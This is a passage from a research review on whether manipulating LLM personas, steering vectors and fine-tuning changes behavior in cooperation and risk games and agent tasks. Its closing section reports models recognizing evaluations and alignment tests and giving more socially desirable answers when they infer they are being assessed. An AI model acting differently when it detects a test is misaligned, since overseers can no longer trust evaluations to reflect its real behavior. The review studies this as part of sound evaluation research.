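Steering can test whether personas fail only because a model treats a questionnaire and a game as unrelated prompts. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the same vectors on questionnaires and in two games of risk. The vectors came from descriptions of traits, instructions for a game or the model's own choices in it. The researchers counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random vectors produced.

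| Source of the vector | Questionnaire scores changed | Behavior changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 tests |
| Instructions for the game | 24 of 32 tests | 11 of 16 tests |
| The model's own choices | Weak, inconsistent effects | 16 of 16 tests |

Vectors from trait descriptions thus had much the same result as Han and colleagues' personas. They failed to change behavior even at strengths up to eight times the standard one. The instruction vectors did change behavior, but only 32% of their effect remained after the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger numbers. Vectors from a model's own choices had the largest effect on behavior, but only 7% of it carried over to the other game. They seem to encode how to play one game boldly rather than a broader disposition to take risks.

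Trait descriptions may have had no effect here because the models were small. In Okada and colleagues' pilot, Big Five statements did affect Llama 3.3 70B. The method also mattered in the Thinking and Feeling experiments, where training changed behavior several times as much as prompts did for each point of change in the questionnaire score.

### Reasoning models and agents

Newer models still describe an assigned personality better than they act it out. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave 471 personas to each of four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with reasoning switched on. Each persona specified levels of the Big Five traits, enjoyment of effortful thinking and "cognitive reflection", the tendency to question a tempting first answer. The assigned levels explained 79% to 96% of the variance in the Big Five scores.

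Cognitive reflection was different because the researchers measured it with trick questions, such as how much dirt is in a hole of a given size. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended reasoning, answered all of them correctly under every persona. In the other three models, 49% to 85% of the personas had perfect scores, compared with under 10% of people. This is partly helpful for a within-model study, since a model that still solves easy puzzles under a persona has kept that capability.

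The same personas also described what they would do about a restaurant booking and about conflicting medical advice. Each model overproduced at least 8 of the 15 coded behaviors by 20 percentage points or more. In people, reflection correlates with some of these behaviors. Claude Sonnet 5 reproduced this correlation for 3 of the 10 behaviors where Weatherhead and colleagues could estimate it reliably. It clearly failed to do so for another 3, and the results for the remaining 4 were uncertain.

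There is less evidence about personas in agents that use software tools. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 27,803 records of agents at work, from 80 models without trait personas. They found six stable patterns of behavior, but the correlations between these patterns and self-reported Big Five scores averaged only .11 in absolute value. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used traits on which models actually differ instead of human traits, and still found a correlation of just .09 between questionnaire scores and human ratings of the models' behavior. Both studies compare different models, so they can't show whether behavior would change if a persona changed one model's scores.

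### A manipulation check or a forecast?

*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) defends questionnaires by arguing that a model has to show a trait consistently across many items, which is harder than repeating a keyword. This is a good reason to use one as a manipulation check, to test whether a persona prompt affected the model. If the score doesn't change, the prompt probably failed, and researchers can fix it before running expensive agent tasks. But an unchanged score doesn't show that steering or fine-tuning failed, because vectors made from a model's own choices changed its behavior with little effect on its scores.

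Predicting behavior requires asking a model what it intends to do in a particular task, rather than whether it is generally cautious. Kocielnik and colleagues compared their 11 models' answers to such questions with how the models behaved, testing sycophancy and three other behaviors. They then repeated the comparison using 30 character descriptions as personas. The table shows the average correlation between answers and behavior within a model.

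| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | No clear change |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

Big Five scores did not correlate above .07 with any of these behaviors, even in the same conversation. The intention questions predicted honesty and implicit bias much better, but the correlation for bias was negative. Models that declared a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers, so the questionnaire was informative about bias only if the person using it knew to reverse the scores.

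The personas made the models' questionnaire answers more stable across conversations in 75% of cases, but they didn't make behavior match those answers. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B had clearly positive correlations between questionnaire scores and behavior across separate conversations (.65 and .66), and personas weakened both. A researcher who saw only the more stable answers might have concluded that the persona had given the model a more consistent character.

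Self-report and behavior can move in opposite directions. In the steering experiments, Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that changes questionnaire answers with one that changes risk-taking, and reversed one of them. Depending on the model, 69% to 89% of these combinations made it report more risk-taking while taking fewer risks, or the reverse. Researchers therefore need to retest a questionnaire when they change the manipulation, even if it predicted behavior well for another kind of variant. In a study of cooperation, they could ask each variant whether it intends to cooperate in a specific game, run the game in a separate conversation, and rely on the answers only for the kinds of variants whose answers have matched their play.

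## When cooperative dispositions are manipulated, does behavior follow?

In games, changing a model's cooperative disposition usually changes its behavior. GPT-4o and GPT-5 stopped cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when researchers set their agreeableness to the lowest score, and a smaller model gave away more than three times as much money when researchers steered it toward altruism. But no published study seems to have tested whether a cooperation score from a game predicts how variants of one model behave in other tasks, such as sharing a budget or answering colleagues' requests.

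### Agreeableness as a number in the prompt

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. All three averaged between 4.15 and 4.31 out of 5 for agreeableness, above the human average of 3.66. The researchers then wrote each model's own trait scores into its prompt, and in further runs changed one score at a time to 1 or 5.

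Each version played ten games of ten rounds against each of five simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects and one moves at random. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game.

With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in every round against every program, and GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated less than after any other change. Setting agreeableness to 5 raised cooperation, but GPT-4o also cooperated more with the programs that always defect or move at random. It earned fewer points than with any other persona. GPT-5 was more selective and lost fewer points. The other four traits made little difference, apart from a weaker effect of extraversion in GPT-3.5-turbo.

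With the payoffs used here (5, 3, 1 and 0), always defecting earns an average of 23.6 points per game against the five programs, compared with 21 for always cooperating. But against tit-for-tat it earns only 14 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last would earn 32. So the persona may have made the models selfish, or it may have made them imitate a character who never cooperates, even when cooperating would earn more points. Asking each persona which moves earn the most against tit-for-tat would help distinguish these explanations, but Sakai and colleagues don't report doing this.

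GPT-5 also played differently when its prompt merely stated its own questionnaire scores. Without the scores, it often cooperated with tit-for-tat and grim trigger until the last round and then defected, which is the best reply to both strategies. When the prompt included the scores, it cooperated in nearly every round and earned less. An accurate description should not have changed its play, so the scores probably acted as an instruction to be agreeable. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and newer models that reason at length may respond differently.

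### Steering traits without describing them

*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (Ong, Lye and colleagues, 2025) used steering vectors for the Big Five traits in Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. The model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs in years of prison. The table shows median rates.

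| Rate | Definition | No steering | Steered toward agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | Cooperates with a program that always defects | 0 | .44 |
| Forgiveness | Cooperates after a random player defects and then cooperates | 0 | .75 |
| Retaliation | Defects in response to a random player's defection | 1.00 | .25 |

Forgiveness rose by .75 and retaliation fell by .75, but these may be the same change. A model that cooperated in three quarters of rounds regardless of the other player's moves would get these two scores. But the steered model did respond to its opponent, since its median defection rate against a program that always cooperates was zero.

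Agreeableness also made the model more honest. In another version of the game, players could say "cooperate" or "defect" before each round, and the unsteered model did something other than what it said at a median rate of .70. Steering toward agreeableness lowered this to 0 with an altruistic partner and .10 with a selfish one. Two agreeable players served 60% fewer years in total than two unsteered players, but agreeable players also did worst individually.

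The vectors for the other traits are a partial control, because they should disturb the model too. None changed forgiveness as much. Ong and colleagues don't report whether any vector made the model less capable.

In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) steered small models with features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits a model's activations into thousands of components, many of which each respond to a single recognizable concept. Chojnacki showed the models all 64 possible histories of a three-round prisoner's dilemma and recorded their probability of defecting in the fourth round.

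In Llama 3 8B, steering toward a feature that responds to phrases about good and bad faith reduced the probability of defection from about 70% to 47%, or about 23 percentage points. Steering away from the feature raised it to 75%. Chojnacki's abstract reports a 28-point reduction, but that figure is the difference between steering toward the feature and steering away from it.

A feature's name is a poor guide to its effect. In Gemma 2B, a feature for "sacrifice" produced a gap of 47 points, while one for "trust" produced a gap of only 3. Chojnacki searched 2,339 features in that model for large effects, and a search of that size could turn up some features with fitting names by chance. Testing the chosen features in new games would show how many of them affect cooperation generally.

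### A graded score in the centipede game

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, used a finer manipulation. Social value orientation is how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome compared with their own. The test has six choices about how to divide points, and the score is an angle:

$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average points for the other} - 50}{\text{average points for oneself} - 50}\right)$$

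Someone who averages 85 points for themselves and 50 for the other person scores 0°, which counts as individualist. Someone who averages 85 for both scores 45°, which counts as prosocial.

The researchers put 56 sets of people's answers into the prompts of eight models, along with the angle and its label. They told the models to act accordingly in a centipede game, where two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. Whoever ends the game gets 75% of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. The first player can take 30 points immediately, or pass and risk getting only 20 on the next turn for a chance at 90 on the turn after. If nobody takes the pot in six turns, the players split it equally in one version and get nothing in the other.

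On average across the models, a higher angle lowered the probability of taking the pot at 11 of the 12 decision points. The exception was the last turn of the version with no final split, where passing leaves both players with nothing. A prosocial player should take the pot there, and the choices had the neutral labels X and Y, so the models seem to have responded to the consequences of their choices.

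This is good evidence that models can turn a graded preference into graded behavior. It's weaker evidence that a measured score predicts behavior, because the researchers wrote the score into the prompt instead of measuring it afterward. When they tested the models without a profile, they found no relationship between the models' own angles and how they played. With only eight models, they could easily have missed a relationship. The angles were also unstable. GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choices instead of making its own.

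Three of the eight models also had less than a 23% chance of passing a test on the rules of the game, while most of the others had more than a 97% chance. But one of the three, GPT-5.4 Mini, came closest to human play in the version with an equal split, so playing like a person doesn't prove that a model understands the game.

### When altruistic language and choices come apart

Researchers often have one AI model rate how cooperative another model's answers sound. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) compared such ratings with the rated model's choices and found that the two sometimes moved in opposite directions.

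The researchers built a vector for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B from answers to 50 moral dilemmas, such as whether to help a coworker or donate to charity. They added this vector, multiplied by values from −5 to 5, while the model played six games. GPT-4.1-mini extracted each decision and rated the response's altruism from 0 to 100.

In the dictator game, the model has $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave an average of $15 without steering and up to $55 at a strength of 3. The vector came from dilemmas rather than games, so its effect carried over to a different kind of task. By contrast, Kocielnik and colleagues derived vectors from choices in one risk game, and these vectors lost most of their effect in another.

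The model's reasons changed too. In the dictator game, it used the word "kind" an average of 1.1 times per response at a steering strength of 3, but almost never without steering. At −3, it used "utility" 1.5 times per response.

Steering away from altruism was much less reliable. Gifts fell slightly as the steering strength was lowered to −2, but rose again under stronger negative steering. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction in the model. Another possible explanation is that steering disrupts the model generally, which could also account for part of the increase under positive steering. They don't report results from steering with random vectors, which could show how large that part is.

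The gap between words and choices first appeared in the apology game, where the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay back. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 5, the altruism rating tripled while the payment rose by only half. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the mismatch, because the payment can't exceed $100 and so could have tripled only if it had started at $33 or less. A strength of 5 is also outside the range of −3 to 3 that Sun and Zhang focus on, which they chose because stronger steering made the responses less coherent.

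Their results for forgiveness are harder to explain away. They built a second vector, for giving people another chance, and tested it in situations where another player had behaved badly. In the trust game, the model can send any part of $100 to the other player, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. Steering toward forgiveness raised the forgiveness rating but made the model send less money.

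The model's responses may explain this. With strong steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence gradually and sent around $30. Without steering, it tended to sympathize with the other player's difficulties and focus on how much it might earn by investing.

Sending less money doesn't necessarily mean the model is less forgiving. Someone might forgive a person who cheated them and still lend them only a small amount. The costly punishment game avoids this ambiguity because the model can pay $5 to take $15 from someone who took more than their share, and gets nothing back. The model's choices became less forgiving in this game too.

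The judge's rating would have predicted the wrong direction of change in these games if used as the disposition score. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the rating did follow the model's choices, but mainly because the judge treated any defection as unaltruistic.

Sun and Zhang also separated the model's own altruism from what it expects of others. They built vectors for expecting altruism or forgiveness and asked the model to predict the other player's move. These vectors changed its predictions more than the vectors for its own behavior did. A model may therefore cooperate more because it has become more generous or because it expects its partner to be more generous.

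Attributes unrelated to cooperation, such as gender, can also affect a model's decisions in the dictator game. Ma (2025), in *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation*, found that steering a model along directions for such attributes can substantially change how those attributes relate to its decisions.

Sun and Zhang checked coherence but not capability. They told the judge that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100 for coherence, so a model could score high while misunderstanding the payoffs.

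### The words "cooperate" and "defect"

A model can also appear cooperative because it responds to the word "cooperate". In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. They changed the game's presentation step by step but kept its structure. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

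| Presentation | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named "Prisoner's Dilemma" | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No name | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No name, payoffs rescaled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Actions renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the actions had their usual names, and cooperated about half the time or less when they didn't. In six other social dilemmas with neutral labels and random payoffs, these models cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds. The smallest model's choices depended more on the name of the game. It nearly always defected when the game was called the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated much more when the name was missing.

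Cooperation also depended on how the models answered and whom they played. When Llama 3 70B reasoned step by step before choosing, it nearly always defected, even with the original labels. The larger models cooperated fully with one another, but when one was paired with Llama 3 8B, both ended up defecting.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos trace the effect to a late surge toward cooperation inside the models, which the last layer partly corrects. They argue that the size of this correction matches how the models play after reasoning. Their results for Llama 3 70B contradict this, because the model keeps the strongest internal lean toward cooperation (82%) yet defects after reasoning.

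They also found a direction in Llama 3 8B that controls its choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Setting the activation along this direction to different values moved the probability of cooperating from 0% to 92.5%. In the stag hunt, two players earn the most by hunting a stag together, but each can play safe by hunting a hare alone. Unexpectedly, the steering that increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma made the model more likely to choose the hare. A variant could therefore score as more cooperative in one game and less cooperative in another.

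This makes some of the earlier results easier to trust than others. Ong and colleagues' prompt uses "cooperate" and "defect", and agreeableness includes the adjective "cooperative", so their vector may partly just make the model more likely to output that word. Wording is a less likely explanation in the centipede game, where the actions are labeled X and Y, and in the dictator game, where the model names an amount of money. It is also less likely in Chojnacki's experiment, which called the actions "green" and "blue". *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) argues that researchers can't tell a general disposition from a quirk of one kind of game by using only a handful of games, and tests 25 models on 38 games instead.

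### Negotiation, research and software teams

None of these manipulation studies measured agents' work outside games. Huh and Mohapatra, in *Steering LLMs for Multi-agent Decision-making using Representation Learning*, learn steering directions from interactions between agents, but they too evaluate those directions on a set of games.

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, tested agents on three kinds of work. Pairs negotiated the sale of a product, teams of five developed research ideas, and teams of three wrote software. A disagreeable persona described every agent in terms such as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". Another persona used more neutral words, such as "direct" and "candid". Each cell below gives the results with no persona, the disagreeable persona and the neutrally worded one. For research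 and software, an AI judge counted the milestones each team reached.

| Model | Sales agreed | Research milestones | Software milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% / 1% / 16% | 10.5 / 3.5 / 8.9 | 11.1 / 9.5 / 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% / 0% / 10% | 10.5 / 10.8 / 12.8 | 12.1 / 12.4 / 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% / 0% / 7% | 9.8 / 5.8 / 6.1 | 12.1 / 8.8 / 8.2 |
| Grok-3 | 0% in every condition | 17.0 / 11.8 / 12.4 | 14.2 / 10.9 / 11.9 |

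An agreeable persona raised the share of negotiations that ended in a sale to 71% for GPT-4o, 60% for Claude and 26% for DeepSeek. GPT-4o's disagreeable agents almost never accepted an offer, but they still changed their own opening offer in 90% of negotiations, compared with 95% for agents without a persona.

Keluskar and colleagues conclude that writing software protects a team from bad communication, because code has to follow formal rules however rudely the agents discuss it. The evidence for this is limited. Three of the four models reached 14% to 27% fewer software milestones with the disagreeable persona. Only Grok-3's drop was statistically significant, but there were only five software tasks, too few to rule out a real loss in the other models. (The paper also gives a lower baseline for DeepSeek, which would reduce its loss to 18%.)

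The neutral wording usually had a smaller effect, so part of the damage may come from words like "unkind" and "harsh" rather than from low agreeableness. But the neutral persona may also describe a weaker or different trait, since someone who is candid and skeptical of consensus can still be cooperative.

A more agreeable agent can get a worse result for the person it represents. In a refund negotiation in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), highly agreeable buyers gave up over 40% of the refund they had first asked for, while disagreeable buyers' concessions stayed below 10% for most of the conversation. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) reports that higher agreeableness lowered GPT-4's own score in simulated disputes, whether it played the buyer or the seller. In people, no personality trait was significantly related to the score.

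These studies show that cooperative personas can change behavior in tasks closer to real work. They don't show that a game score can predict the change, because none of them reports a game score for the same variants.

### From a game to another task

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing transfer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a prisoner's dilemma between two teams, in which teammates discuss each move and then vote. One trained agent in a team of five raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%.

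The researchers then moved the model to Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents need two resources to survive and can trade with their neighbors. They used the same prompt to instruct trained and untrained agents to be exploitative. Trained agents completed a trade in 91.5% of encounters and untrained agents in 21.6%. Old age, rather than starvation, caused 85% of deaths among trained agents and 13% among untrained agents.

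The trained agent may have carried over a cooperative disposition, a skill such as persuasion, or both. Hsing and colleagues chose training examples with persuasive arguments. When the trained agent could announce its vote but not argue for it, its team's cooperation fell from 62% to 38%. Better negotiation could also produce more trades in Sugarscape. The larger model that wrote the training examples did worse than the trained agent in the team game, so general capability is a less likely explanation, but a specific skill is still possible.

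The trained agents' self-descriptions hardly changed, rising by an average of 0.046 from a starting value of −0.8 on a scale from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism). The study also had only two versions of the model, so it can't show whether a version that cooperates somewhat more in the game also trades somewhat more.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tests 41 open-weight models in six games. The models' behavior in the games predicts how well teams do on scientific tasks with shared limits, such as a fixed number of computing hours. But the models range from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, so cooperativeness and capability probably vary together. No study found so far repeats this comparison with variants of a single model.

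The setting in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would suit such a study. Agents share a fishery for up to 12 months, discuss how much to catch, and lose everything if they overfish. Each team uses one model. The results with personas and steering showed that this doesn't guarantee constant capability, although the paper describes it as doing so.

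### The missing experiment

Researchers could start with one open-weight model that is good at agent work and make 60 variants of it, 20 each with persona prompts, steering and fine-tuning, including neutral personas and random vectors as placebos. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) found that steering changed economic choices gradually while prompts tended to have all-or-nothing effects, so the steered variants could provide intermediate levels of cooperation. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting negotiators' warmth and dominance on a scale from 0 to 100 but warn that equal steps may not produce equal changes in behavior. The researchers would therefore measure every variant's cooperation instead of assuming it matches the intended level.

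Each variant would play a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt with neutral labels that change from game to game. It would play each game with one partner that returns cooperation and one that doesn't, and the researchers would score the two separately. A dictator game would measure generosity when the other player can't respond.

For the downstream task, each variant would join a software team with two scripted colleagues. It would have 100 steps to fix its own bug and share ten hours of computing time with them. The colleagues would send ten requests, such as reviewing a change or finding a missing file, and answering each request would take about three steps. Only one colleague would return favors. The prompt would explain the job without mentioning cooperation. The researchers would record how many requests the variant tried to answer, whether its help passed a hidden test, and how much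 of the shared computing time it used.

The capability check would have the variant fix a similar bug with the same tools but no colleagues. It should also include questions about which moves earn the most in each game.

The researchers would first predict the number of requests answered from the type and strength of the manipulation and the capability results, then add the game scores as a predictor. With 60 variants and six control variables, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of .37. In a stricter test, they would fit the prediction on the persona and steering variants and apply it to the fine-tuned ones.

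Comparing help given to the two colleagues would help explain a positive result. If game scores predicted help only for the colleague who returns favors, the scores would probably reflect an expectation of being repaid. If they predicted help for both, they would be better evidence of a general willingness to cooperate. If they did not improve the forecast, a developer who wants a cooperative agent would do better to test the agent on a sample of the actual work.

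## What else changes when a disposition is manipulated?

A variant can pass every capability check and still behave differently for reasons that have little to do with the disposition under study. Steering a model toward one behavior, for example, usually changes 20 to 30 others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models toward about 50 behaviors each and found detectable side effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested. (This is a different group from the one that steered Mistral-Nemo in the prisoner's dilemma.)

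### Spillover into other behaviors

The researchers listed 67 behaviors, including initiative, empathy, thoroughness and strictness in refusing requests. They built a steering vector for each one in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behavior they targeted. Each model answered 96 prompts with each of its vectors applied, ranging from vague requests and coding problems to angry complaints and borderline-harmful questions. It answered each prompt four times at each of five steering strengths, all weak enough to keep the text coherent. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

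Steering a model toward one disposition can also change its ratings on other behaviors. Each side effect is measured as the change in one of those ratings from the lowest steering strength to the highest. The median detectable side effect was .20 to .25 points, and a few exceeded a full point. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering toward noticing harmful intent changed 9. In a small control experiment, random vectors changed the ratings by about .007 points, so general disturbance doesn't explain these effects.

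A single pattern, which runs from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounts for about 64% of the variance in the side effects. For instance, steering that makes a model show more initiative also tends to add examples and explanations. A bias toward long answers in the judge's ratings is probably not the main cause, because answer length alone explains at most 19% of the variance and the ratings of unsteered answers contain no pattern nearly as strong. About half of the individual side effects remain largely unchanged when the researchers remove the elaborate-to-terse pattern.

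This could easily produce a false result in a study of cooperation. If the cooperative answers used to build a vector are more elaborate than the selfish ones, the vector may make an agent volunteer for more work and write fuller replies. The agent would then complete more of its colleagues' requests, and the researchers would attribute this to cooperativeness. Comparing the variant with one steered the opposite way would not reveal the mistake. Ong and colleagues measured side effects as slopes across negative and positive steering strengths, so the effects they found tend to reverse when the steering does.

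The similarity between two steering vectors, such as the cosine between those for cooperativeness and initiative, only weakly predicts how steering one behavior will affect the other. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects. One reason is that a similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't capture side effects that depend on which behavior is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors that affected each other detectably, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. A low cosine with the refusal vector also didn't show that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

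Ong and colleagues tried to forecast side effects without steering the model. From ordinary text, they learned a matrix W that predicts activations a few layers after the steering point, and a probe r<sub>j</sub> that recognizes behavior j in those later activations. The forecast for steering with vector v<sub>i</sub> is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = r_j^{\top} W v_i$$

A positive number means that steering toward behavior i should increase behavior j. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine got 66% to 75% right among its own top 10%, and the difference between the two methods was too small to detect in any of the three models.

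The size of a side effect depended more on the affected behavior (34% to 49% of the variance) than on the steered one (5% to 15%). Researchers could therefore use a few vectors to find which behaviors change easily, then measure those behaviors in every variant. They can also match the cooperative and selfish answers for length and detail before building the vector. Even with both steps, they could miss a behavior that matters.

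### Obeying the same prompt twice

Studies of persona prompts, such as *The Personality Illusion* and the one by Kocielnik and colleagues, usually keep the persona in place for both the disposition test and the later task. If the persona describes someone who always helps colleagues, the model can agree with a questionnaire item about helping and later help a colleague just by following that description both times.

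Suppose P is how much cooperation each persona's text calls for. It correlates .90 with the questionnaire score and .70 with behavior. If the score and the behavior have nothing in common except the persona, they will correlate

$$r_{DY} = r_{PD}\,r_{PY} = .90 \times .70 = .63$$

Someone who had read the personas would learn nothing more from the scores, even though a correlation of .63 would look like strong evidence for the questionnaire. Running the two tests in separate conversations doesn't solve this, because both conversations include the persona.

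*AgentPersonaBench* (2026) makes the persona less like an instruction. The trait is one detail among hundreds in a complete description of a person, and the agent's task is an everyday errand that doesn't mention the trait. To act on the trait, the agent has to connect it to the errand by itself. A program then checks what the agent did, rather than how it describes itself. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a model that connects the trait to the errand may also connect it to a questionnaire.

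Mentioning a trait can also give it too much weight. Gui and Toubia tried to fix their shopping experiment by stating the price of a competing product. The simulated shoppers then bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, although real shoppers often don't compare prices. Giving the model more facts about each shopper improved its predictions at first, but the predictions got worse again with up to 30 facts. Similarly, a persona that mentions cooperation could make it the deciding factor in tasks where it would normally matter little.

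Steering and fine-tuning don't require the same text in both tests, but the same vector or trained weights still affect both. A vector that makes the word "help" more likely can raise a questionnaire score and change an agent's messages without making the agent more willing to give up its own time.

### What a persona implies about the situation

A persona may also change a model's expectations about the other player. The prompt "you are a loyal member of a close team" describes a disposition, but it also implies that the teammates are loyal. The model might cooperate more because it expects them to cooperate in return.

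Political scientists have studied this problem in surveys. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, consider experiments that describe a country as a democracy to some people and as a non-democracy to others. To isolate the effect of democracy, the two descriptions must leave people with the same beliefs about everything else that democracy itself doesn't affect. The paper calls this information equivalence. If Z is the wording a person sees and B is that person's beliefs about the background, it requires

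$$B(Z=1) = B(Z=0)$$

This is the exclusion restriction applied to beliefs. It is hard to meet because people use what they know about the world to fill in what a description leaves out. Democracies are more often rich and European, so a reader who learns that a country is a democracy will reasonably guess that it is richer and more likely to be in Europe.

Dafoe and colleagues tested this with 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. The researchers also asked about ten background features, such as the country's religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States ten years earlier. These questions are placebo tests, because the answers should not depend on the wording. With the basic description, the answers to all ten questions differed detectably between the two groups.

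They then tried three remedies:

- Asking people to think about the situation in general terms made little difference.
- Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences in those beliefs and closely related ones, but not in beliefs about religion or oil.
- Describing an assassination attempt that either succeeded and led to a dictatorship, or failed and left a democracy in place, worked best. Chance decided what kind of government the country had, so its government told readers little about its background.

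The imbalance could have produced a false result, but in this case all the designs led to the same conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy.

Each remedy has an equivalent for language models. Researchers could tell the agent that the other player copies its last move, which would hold that belief constant but not others, such as how long the agent expects the game to last. They could also tell every agent that a lottery gave half the team a cooperative work style and half a competitive one, independently of their colleagues' styles. An agent assigned the cooperative style would then have less reason to assume that its colleagues are cooperative too.

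If a model is told that its personality was assigned by lottery, it should also be told the odds. In an experiment on workplace childcare, Dafoe and colleagues described a lottery for places, but winners and losers still formed different beliefs about the company, possibly because winning suggested that there were many places. Another disadvantage of a personality lottery is that it sounds like an experiment.

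Placebo questions are easier to use with models than with people, because researchers can ask them in a copy of the conversation and leave the original untouched. They could ask each variant what its partner will probably do, whether it will meet that partner again and what the researchers hope to find. The answers may not reflect the assumptions that guide the model's choices, so matching answers are only weak evidence of information equivalence.

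Researchers also have to decide beforehand which beliefs belong to the disposition. For example, a model made more cooperative may also expect more from its partner. That is part of the intended change if cooperativeness is defined to include trust in others, but a side effect if it is defined as concern for the other player's outcome.

### Recognizing the test

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from .76 to .89, where guessing gives .50 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors, so models released since then may do better.

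The researchers asked the models directly, so the results show that models can recognize tests, but not how often they do so unprompted. A model's writing is a poor measure of how often this happens, because the model may have information about being tested without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separates what a model represents internally from what it expresses, and finds that simple probes can distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of all six models it examines.

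*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognize alignment tests and often identify their exact purpose.

Models are especially good at identifying what questionnaires measure. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, asked models which trait or value each item measures. The models' average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was between .69 and .83 on four standard questionnaires. It was only .09 on replies to realistic requests for advice, although human ratings had linked those replies to the same traits and values.

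Song and colleagues then rewrote the questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of a person who keeps conversations going after others have run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variance in the models' answers to the original Big Five questionnaire, but 24% after the rewrite. This weakens the argument that consistent answers across many items are good evidence of a trait, because a model can be consistent by recognizing which items belong together.

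A manipulation can look weaker than it is when the model recognizes that it is being assessed. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models gave more socially desirable answers once they had seen enough items to infer that someone was assessing them. A variant with a ruthless persona might therefore describe itself as kinder than it acts. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) reduces this problem by making models choose between statements that are about equally desirable. Neither choice then makes the model look much better, but the model may still recognize what the statements measure.

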